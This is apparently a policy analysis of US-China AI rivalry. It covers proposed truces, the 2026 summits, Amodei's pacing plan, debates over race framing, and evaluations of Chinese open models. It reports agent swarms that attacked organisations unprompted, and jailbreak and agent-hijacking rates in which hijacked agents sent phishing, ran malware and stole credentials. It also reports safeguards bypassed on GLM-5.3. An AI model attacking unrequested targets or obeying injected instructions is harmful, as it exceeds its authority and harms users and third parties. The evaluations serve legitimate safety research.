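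A joint laboratory is meant to solve this by staying ahead of all others, so that each government can be confident it is using the most capable model. Goldstein and Salib imagined merging the talent of companies like OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI investment to it, and it would adapt one base model into an American and a Chinese version. Goldstein and Salib also wanted the two countries to split the compute for running the models roughly equally, because a model is of little use to a country without the chips to run it.

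It would be very hard to persuade the US government to accept the equal split. In April 2026 China had about 2.8 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. If American companies controlled the rest, and each country used 60 to 80% of its chips to run finished models, the United States would have to give China 4 to 6 million. That is more than China's entire stock, and the export controls are meant to limit China's access to such chips.

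The laboratory also leaves the problem of cheating largely unsolved, since either government could keep its best engineers at home in a secret project. Goldstein and Salib cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, though they acknowledge that its inspections later broke down. They argue that the most powerful AI will need industrial facilities too large to hide, and they think inspection would be easier because inspectors would have to find only the very best models.

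Their point about size looked better in 2025 than it does now. In December 2026 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. About 20,000 chips of the H100's generation can complete that many in five months. Such a cluster would be less than 1% of China's compute, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99% of that compute to rule one out. A secret project would also need chips for experiments, which would make it larger and easier to find. Even so, inspectors would need much better information than anyone had in 2026, when estimates of China's total ranged from 1.8 million to 4.8 million chips.

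### Whether parity would last

Amodei argued in January 2025 that parity would favour China, which could put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI. That risk would make a truce worth less to Americans. Suppose they value a truce at 70 if it holds and 0 if it ends in Chinese dominance, and think each outcome has a 50% chance. The truce is then worth only 35 to them, so they should race at parity.

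Anthropic makes a similar case in an essay about 2028. In its good scenario, democracies have a commanding lead. In the other, China is competitive near the frontier because the US government failed to build on its lead or loosened the chip rules. Anthropic treats a close race as the result of a policy failure, while Goldstein and Salib treat it as an opportunity to negotiate.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026), who writes about education and AI, agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he objects that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination, when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume the United States could still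 control AI that powerful. Amodei needs to answer these questions because the low value he assigns to a truce depends on China being able to turn parity into dominance.

### The talks of 2026

In November 2024, before R1 existed, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon (China Focus, *The Window Before the Workarounds*, 2026). Official talks on AI safety then stopped for about two years, according to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026).

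AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent named weaponisation and runaway AI as dangers for the leaders to discuss. The column also describes a meeting in Beijing where its author mentioned that the Americans and Soviets had built up nuclear coordination over the decade after the Cuban missile crisis. A Chinese counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

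In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing internally had hacked other organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of that month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement calling on the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. But on 8 September Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

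In a post setting out conditions for talks, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV said the two sides should separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and Washington should show that any rules would also bind American companies. Thorbecke reports that a social media account linked to the broadcaster had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China.

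Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text each government published. Both announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange no later than November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. They differ mainly in terminology, as the American text uses Trump's term for AI, "super intelligence". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) describes the summit as producing few breakthroughs and reports that the White House also announced coal purchases and two pandas.

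In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank outside AI safety circles, had asked for five results: a hotline, regular meetings, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a commitment to publish research on controlling AI, and a joint presidential statement on the risk of losing control of it. The agreement included roughly the first two. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists only the dialogue and the channel.

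The presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's later column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should stay under human control. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear accord, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this agreement.

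By early December the two governments had therefore agreed in writing to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit anything, and no joint laboratory existed. This is closer to Thorbecke's recommendation that each side let the other see what it fears and how it is managing the danger, so that suspicion does not become an excuse to speed up.

### Amodei's plan to pace development

In September 2026, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that since about that summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was his alarm at one of the July incidents, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more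 capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

He proposed three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way.
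- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Pacing here means slowing development, not stopping it. Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time to make models safer. He also said a coordinated plan would not sacrifice the American lead.

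*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, added proposals for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. Anthropic adopted a version of this limit. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Parekh also reports that Anthropic will delay the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks.

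Amodei still opposed a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wanted the United States to seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Rhodium Group explains the reasoning: if self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can safely slow down only if something also slows China.

If a 90-day wait delayed every American model by the full 90 days and China carried on as before, a three-month Chinese lag would disappear after one generation of models, and an eight-month lag would disappear during the third.

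AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit. Nobody knows how much of each American delay would pass on to China, but if half did, a three-month lag would last for two generations instead of one.

In the terms of Armstrong and his colleagues, Amodei wants to keep the gap wide and use part of it for safety. That is reasonable if the controls work, but it makes an agreement with China harder to reach. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place. In the calculation above, such a deal would be worth much less than 70 to Beijing. Goldstein and Salib now want Washington to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal, a more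 coercive approach than theirs in 2025.

Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese officials had pushed back against a slowdown, while people in technology and policy were sceptical but did not reject the idea, much like their American counterparts. In the United States, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Elon Musk would refuse whatever China did (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

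### Whether the narrower gap caused any of this

Goldstein and Salib were advising governments, not forecasting what they would do. But if governments follow that advice, they should become more interested in a truce when the gap narrows. Anthropic told the U.S. Congress in 2025 that R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. This is the largest sudden narrowing anyone has reported, and no official safety talks followed for well over a year. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call", and much of Washington responded by arguing over how to win the race.

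When the talks resumed, the lag was about as long as it had been in January 2025. AI had become much more dangerous in the meantime, and most accounts say this is why the talks resumed. Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks. Amodei's two reasons for pacing are about what AI systems can do, not about China's position. The July incidents can't be the whole explanation, since Bessent was already talking about runaway AI in May. But a month before that, Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

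China's likely motive also has little to do with parity. The Center for American Progress suspects that Beijing's greatest fear is an American company rushing out a model it can't control. China would still have that fear, perhaps more strongly, if its own companies were years behind.

The gap probably mattered less directly, because its small size made China a necessary party to any slowdown. If China had been five years behind, American companies could have slowed down without its agreement, and Bessent's reason for refusing to pause would have made no sense. But fear of the technology seems to have brought the two governments into talks.

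The next year or two may help distinguish between these explanations. If the rule on remote access widens the gap in 2027, Goldstein and Salib's reasoning implies that Washington will lose interest in a deal and Beijing will become more interested. If fear of AI is the main cause, both governments should become more interested after serious incidents, whatever happens to the gap.

### Verdict

Goldstein and Salib were right that parity can make a truce more valuable, but only for governments that value the truce highly and can detect cheating. Parity also makes cheating more tempting. Their proposed joint laboratory was no closer to existing by December 2026. The United States and China did start talking about AI that year, but probably because the technology had become more frightening rather than because the gap had narrowed.

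## The claim that talk of a race does the damage

Goldstein and Salib accepted that the United States and China were in a race and asked whether the two countries should end it. Other critics think it was wrong from the start to call it a race, and that believing in one is more dangerous than anything China is likely to do. Graylin and Triolo (2025) made this case in *There can be no winners in a US-China AI arms race*, which MIT Technology Review published the day after R1's release. Alvin Graylin is a technology executive who ran the electronics company HTC in China, and Paul Triolo advises companies on Chinese technology policy. Both are outside AI safety circles, and they complained that the safety experts who get the most coverage scare the public.

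Graylin and Triolo wrote that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "essentially disappeared", and that Chinese companies got similar results with a small fraction of the compute. The article never mentions DeepSeek, but its links, which Longterm Wiki preserves, show that the evidence for similar results was news coverage of R1-Lite, the preview DeepSeek showed in November 2024. They had therefore reached their view without the full R1, whose release then made them look prescient. They still overstated the case, since R1 was between six weeks and four months behind.

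### The case against the race

The critics say that AI development is not a race because it has no finish line. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) contrast it with the space race, which had an obvious end in reaching the Moon. They argue that a country could win an AI arms race permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer its rival, wreck the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into submission. They think politicians who want such a victory should say so openly.

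The critics also argue that knowledge spreads too fast for anyone to stay far ahead. Arbel and Tokson's main example is R1, which DeepSeek built after o1 had shown that long reasoning worked. On this view, an American company that speeds up also speeds up its rivals. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades. Those leads depend on factories and manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a paper.

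If rival models are about equally good, customers can switch between them on price. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points to the coding tool Cursor, whose most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. He concludes that the advantage will go to the country that uses AI most widely in its economy. He compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game theory example in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. In his version, the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself while China collects hares. The comparison assumes what Graylin needs to prove, that the United States can't succeed alone. American companies may well be able to build superintelligence without China's help.

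Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race produces one, because each government takes the other's investment as a sign of aggression and invests more. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which cites V3 and R1, Triolo warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to building AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have.

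The critics' view predicts that Americans would use the alarm over R1 to speed up AI development and weaken safety rules. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist prominent in AI safety, thought the acceleration had begun by February 2025. The Malaysian newspaper The Sun quoted him in *International report warns against loss of control over AI* as saying that DeepSeek had "sped up the race, which isn't good for safety". The critics' view also predicts that nobody would gain lasting dominance by being first.

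American companies were using China as an argument against regulation long before R1. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg did so before the Senate in 2018. In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". A fair test of R1's effect therefore has to leave out general talk about China and look at decisions for which somebody cited DeepSeek as a reason.

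### Decisions that came before the alarm

On 20 January 2025, the day R1 came out, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had imposed basic safety reporting requirements on companies. R1 can hardly have caused the revocation so soon after its release. A week later Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said R1 showed that the president "was right to rescind" the order, because it had held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. Meyer (2025), in *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations of its own.

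The same is true of Stargate, a $500 billion plan for AI data centres that Trump announced days before the market fell. In a speech on 27 January, he called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" and said its low costs could be "very much a positive development", according to The Hill's *Trump: DeepSeek ‘wake-up call’ for US tech giants*.

OpenAI's lobbying is the clearest case of an old request with a new justification. In its March 2025 suggestions to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025) wrote that DeepSeek showed the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". It asked the federal government to protect companies that cooperated voluntarily from state frontier model safety laws, and named SB 1047 as an example.

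OpenAI had asked for much the same thing in *AI in America* (2025), published on 13 January, a week before R1. The title of Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint": Invest in AI to beat China* (2025) suggests that China was already part of the pitch. In *Star-Spangled AI*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) read the January document as a request for "total preemption" of state safety rules. OpenAI wrote that its March proposals came from the January document or, in the case of copyright, updated it.

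The best-known example of R1 speeding up a release is also doubtful. On 27 January OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 on X and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. But Altman had announced on 17 January that outside safety researchers had already tested o3-mini and that it would ship in about two weeks. It came out on time, and R1 did not cut those tests short. OpenAI may have brought forward later models, but Altman did not say which.

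### Decisions that R1 may have changed

Meta reportedly set up engineering "war rooms" after the release to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, according to Arbel and Tokson. This is a case of R1 speeding up an American company, though it did not involve safety rules.

OpenAI's copyright proposal is a possible second case. OpenAI argued that if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies lost the legal right to use copyrighted work, "the race for AI is effectively over". OpenAI had revised this part of its January proposals and cited DeepSeek in the new version. But copyright law protects the income of writers and publishers, so weakening it would not make AI more dangerous.

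Some people used R1 to argue for more oversight. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* reports that Anthropic named R1 in its submission to the White House. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, reports that Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls and government oversight of tests of models for national security risks. *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025), from the law firm Mintz, says that in the first week lawmakers and companies were calling for clearer federal AI standards, and that R1 raised doubts about Trump's hands-off approach.

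Congress was divided in the same way. In 2025, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, discussed DeepSeek in testimony to the House science committee. He recommended action on research, energy and talent, all of which would speed up American AI. After another House hearing that June, Anthropic's Jack Clark was asked about R1 in writing. The question, published by the U.S. Congress, was how Congress should "require or incentivize safety evaluations of foreign AI systems". Such a rule would have increased testing only for foreign models.

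The strongest race talk in Congress was about China in general. In May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued in advertisements that China must not gain the advantage. The ban was the year's largest attempt to weaken safety rules, and it failed in July, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

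The White House published its AI Action Plan the same month and opened it by declaring a race for global dominance. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises a plan to remove regulations and take each state's AI rules into account when awarding funds. The plan also prioritises biosecurity, model testing and interpretability, which is research into how models work inside. The race clearly influenced the plan. But an administration that had revoked Biden's safety order on its first day would probably have written much the same plan without R1. R1 may have helped the administration win support for the plan, but that effect is much harder to measure.

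### How long American leads lasted

The critics' other prediction is easier to check. The table shows how long several leading American models stayed ahead of every Chinese one. The first three rows use the ECI, and the last uses the Progress Index. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Claude Fable 5, which has nearly the same ECI score as Mythos Preview.

| American model | Release | Chinese model that passed it | Time ahead |
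|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | The first to do so, in May 2024 | 14 months |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (restricted) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 6 months |

None of these leads lasted much more than a year. But each time, American companies had released a better model before China caught up with the old one, so the United States stayed ahead. The critics are right that a model soon loses its lead, but a country can stay ahead for years if its companies keep releasing better models.

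Graylin uses Mythos Preview to show how quickly an advantage disappears. He notes that GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, was about as good at hacking. OpenAI released it 16 days after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. But OpenAI is also American, and in October 2026 the best Chinese models were still six to seven months behind in hacking.

In markets, the evidence depends on whether one counts use or money. Graylin reports that four of the six most used models on OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese. By July the four leading American companies' closed models had only 23% of its traffic. But Graylin also puts the price of Chinese models at about a tenth of the American price. If all the other traffic were that cheap, the four American companies would still receive about three quarters of the money:

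$$\frac{23}{23 + 77 \times 0.1} \approx 0.75$$

OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch models, since the service is designed for switching. Its figures therefore probably understate brand loyalty.

Nvidia's lead in chips has lasted much longer than any lead in models. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's. This fits Arbel and Tokson's exception for technologies that depend on factories, and it gives hawks a good reason to focus on chips.

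### The reply from self-improving AI

Hawks reply that past leads are a poor guide to the one that matters, because they, like Amodei, expect self-improving AI to turn a short lead into a lasting one. According to Transformer, American policy circles call this a "decisive strategic advantage".

A simple model shows why a short lead might start to matter more. Suppose both countries' AI improves along the same curve, with China a fixed time behind. If ability, measured by how much useful work the AI can do, doubles at regular intervals, the American advantage is:

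$$\text{advantage} = 2^{\,\text{lag} / \text{doubling time}}$$

If Chinese AI is three months behind American AI and capability doubles every six months, American AI can do 1.4 times as much as Chinese AI. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one month, the same lag lets American AI do 8 times as much, and at half a month, 64 times as much.

Arbel and Tokson reply that this kind of growth is unlikely to last. Returns usually diminish, and AI would run into limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity. Once American progress slowed, China would have the same fast growth a few months later and catch up. This is a reasonable objection to permanent dominance by technical means alone, but hawks can answer that a 64-fold advantage need only last long enough for a government to use it.

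The hawks' case is weakest on how a government would use a lead in AI. Arbel and Tokson doubt that even very advanced AI could disable China's nuclear weapons, many of which are not connected to networks. Graylin recalls that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own within four years. A rival that expected to lose everything might also attack first. As Triolo points out, Amodei himself warned in 2017 that an AI race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

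The speed-up Amodei described in September 2026 had not stopped China from keeping up by December, since Moonshot had matched Claude Fable 5.1 within eight weeks. But models could not yet build their successors without human help, so the situation the hawks describe had not arrived.

### What safety rules cost

The critics want to stop racing so that governments can regulate AI more carefully. Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in safety circles, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the United States could adopt safety rules without losing its lead, even if the race is real. He estimates that the United States has ten times as much compute as China, which he considers worth a lead of one to two years. He guesses that the tests required by the main state safety bills would cost a company $25 million per model, a thousandth of what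 it might spend on training GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1% of training spending. Alexander adds another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits, which cuts the American compute advantage from 10 times to about 9.8.

His figures also give the cost in time. If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, a 2% rise in costs is worth:

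$$\log_{10}(1.02) \times (1 \text{ to } 2 \text{ years}) \approx 3 \text{ to } 6 \text{ days}$$

Alexander compares this with chip sales. He cites an Institute for Progress projection that selling advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage in newly added compute to about twofold. By the same method, a fall from tenfold to twofold would set the United States back 8 to 17 months. He accuses Sacks and others of opposing safety rules for the sake of the race while supporting sales that would do far more to lose it. He also argues that some safety rules would help the United States compete, because secure data centres keep out Chinese spies, and chips that report their location are harder to smuggle.

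His cost estimate relies on very expensive training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed, would cost about $140 million on H100s running at 40% of peak speed and costing $2 an hour each. Tests costing $25 million would add 18%, but a company with Anthropic's compute budget could easily afford them.

Delay is a more serious problem for Alexander's argument. The bills he discussed mainly require companies to publish safety plans, test for dangerous abilities and report what they find. Amodei's proposed "speed limit" includes a wait of 60 to 90 days, at least ten times the delay implied by Alexander's figures. Alexander's argument works well for the laws of 2025 but does not cover the stronger rules people were proposing by the end of 2026.

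### Verdict

Companies and politicians used talk of a race to argue against safety rules after R1, but they had done so for years, and the release changed few of their decisions. The critics were right that no single American model would stay ahead for long, but they have not shown that a lead is worthless. The United States kept its lead throughout by releasing better models, and nobody yet knows how much a lead of a few months would matter once AI can improve itself without human help.

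## The claim that Chinese open models would be less safe

Just over two weeks after R1's release, Dario Amodei told ChinaTalk that a DeepSeek model had done "the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" at withholding information about biological weapons. This fit the hawks' expectation that Chinese companies would release capable models with weak safeguards. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank outside AI safety circles, called China's advanced AI a serious and growing threat to American security and noted that Chinese developers release it with open weights.

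Cooperation advocates expected Chinese companies to adopt common safety practices once their models were strong enough to need them. Heim and Huang thought falling costs would spread AI capabilities whatever governments did. They wanted the United States to pair export controls with institutions that assess AI risks and with defences against harmful uses.

If the hawks are right, Chinese models should comply with dangerous requests far more often than American models of the same age and kind, and the gap should persist. If the cooperation advocates are right, it should shrink as Chinese models improve. Heim and Huang's view implies that abilities one company holds back for safety will soon appear in models anyone can download.

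### What Amodei's test measured

Anthropic tests models on whether they can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. A model can pass such a test because it lacks the information or because it refuses to give it. Amodei complained about the DeepSeek model's failure to refuse, saying it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He did not think models were dangerous in this way yet, but thought they might be later in 2025 or in 2026.

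He gave no scores and did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, so outsiders could not check the result. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had published a more open test a few days earlier. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers tested R1 with 50 prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and R1 blocked none. OpenAI's o1-preview gave harmful answers to 13 of the 50 (26%).

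Other American models did much worse than o1-preview. Cisco reported failure rates of 96% for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B and 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 failed on only two more prompts than Llama, the leading American open model, and all three models did about equally badly on chemical and biological questions. On this test, DeepSeek was far behind the best American practice but close to some large American companies.

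Some Chinese commentators took Amodei's remarks as an excuse. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* translates a post that accepted the importance of safety but warned against using it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". Amodei had asked for a ban on H20 exports in the same interview, so the suspicion was understandable. But he also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which suggests he wasn't only looking for an excuse.

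### CAISI's evaluation of 2025

CAISI published a much larger evaluation on 30 September 2025. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, summarises it in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared R1, its updated version R1-0528 and the later V3.1 with four American models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own machines. The results therefore describe the models that anyone can download, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service.

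One set of tests covered jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a request it should refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Another set of tests covered agent hijacking, in which an AI agent working for its user comes across a stranger's malicious instructions and follows them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed such instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents built on the leading American models. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

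A ratio of 12 says little about how safe the American models were. Ticong gives the rates for one task, stealing security codes, which the original R1 attempted in 37% of tests and American models in 4%. If an agent met ten such attacks and each was independent of the others, its chance of falling for at least one would be:

$$1 - 0.63^{10} \approx 99\% \ \text{(R1)}, \qquad 1 - 0.96^{10} \approx 34\% \ \text{(American models)}$$

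A careful company should not have left either agent alone with its passwords.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". That is a reason to treat the report with some caution, but DeepSeek's own findings support the same conclusion. The peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper, published that September, included a safety assessment that rated the model as moderately safe, about as safe as the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek said that the risk controls on its own service made R1 considerably safer. It also acknowledged that jailbreaks could make the model produce dangerous content, and that other people could train away its protections. DeepSeek was defending its service and CAISI was criticising the weights, so both can be correct.

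### Promises and later models

Chinese companies had made safety promises before R1. Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. That December, more than a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that covered safety testing and transparency. DeepSeek released R1 a month later, so its signature evidently did not ensure strong safeguards. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy in the AI safety community, published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

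The models themselves are better evidence of change. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model, in June 2026. The results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) were mixed:

| Test | GLM-5.2's result |
|---|---|
| Hijacking, using the best of 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking, using attacks tailored to each model | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as American closed ones |
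| 30 openly malicious hacking requests, with and without public jailbreaks | Refused most |
| 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions in biology | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones |

R1-0528 was tested differently, so the scores can't be compared directly. Even so, a model that no public attack could hijack is a large improvement on the DeepSeek models of a year earlier. Z.ai had a commercial reason to prevent hijacking, because businesses won't trust an agent that outsiders can control. Refusing questions about biology earns a company very little, which may explain why GLM-5.2 improved less in that area.

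Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out a month later. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or break into a simulated company network. It completed the full attack on the network in one of ten attempts. The network was small and had no active defenders, but K3 was due to become freely downloadable within days.

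### Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's cut

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen the safeguards. A Concordia AI researcher told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had previously given safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights. Z.ai also limited the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, which Baptista and Chen compared to Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview.

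Z.ai was partly responsible for the danger. It had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes results from Z.ai's model card, in which the company says the model's hacking ability developed faster than it expected. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on a test of building working attacks, up from GLM-5.2's 24.4.

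The delay seems to have achieved little. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists the protections that Z.ai added: screening of risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring.

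A month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone with enough hardware can download GLM-5.3 and repeat the tests on it.

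In October, Moonshot tried something that does stay with the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. It also trained a version without the cuts and ran both through an in-house test of attacks on real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
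| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, so the safer version was still far better at hacking than the model Moonshot had released three months earlier.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. The scores fit that aim, since K3.1 Pro scored slightly below DeepSeek's open model with the cuts and would have beaten it without them. This standard is weak because each company can release whatever another has already released, so the limit rises whenever one of them ignores it.

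Moonshot ran these tests itself, but Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, considers such a frank account unusual for a model launch. Publishing both scores showed outsiders what the safeguard achieved and roughly how large its drawbacks were, which is more useful than a general promise to be careful.

### Nationality, open weights or money

Most of these tests compared Chinese open models with American closed ones, so they can't show whether the developer's country or the open weights made the difference. In its test of GLM-5.2, for example, CAISI ran the American models with the extra filters that their developers provide and the Chinese models without any, because that is how people would use each in practice. This is a sensible way to measure risk, but it means the comparison includes the effect of open weights.

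American open models help to separate the two. In Cisco's test, Llama 3.1-405B did almost as badly as R1, which suggests that nationality mattered little in early 2025. CAISI's evaluation that September may point the other way. NIST gives no separate jailbreak result for gpt-oss, but if the 8% was a plain average of all four American models, gpt-oss can have complied with at most 32% of the requests, even if the other three refused every one:

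$$4 \times 8\% = 32\%$$

That would be about a third of R1-0528's 94%. In that case, open weights did not prevent much better refusals, and DeepSeek had done less to achieve them. NIST does not say which American models were in the average, so this is only suggestive.

Open and closed models can also be compared within one company. *How We Evaluate Model Risk* (Hofer, Fischer and Baader, 2026) runs models as agents and attacks them with methods that adapt to their responses. On its scale from 0 to 1,000, where lower is safer, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scores 316, and GPT-5, a closed model OpenAI released the same week, scores 221. The open model is also smaller and less capable, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI released about a year later, scores 83. That drop from GPT-5 is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and the open model.

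Chinese open models also differ from one another. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 harder to hijack than the DeepSeek and Moonshot models it tested. Money is not an obvious explanation, since Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million. A shortage of money or chips could still limit filters that check every request, since each check uses computing power. Nobody has published the safety budgets that would settle this.

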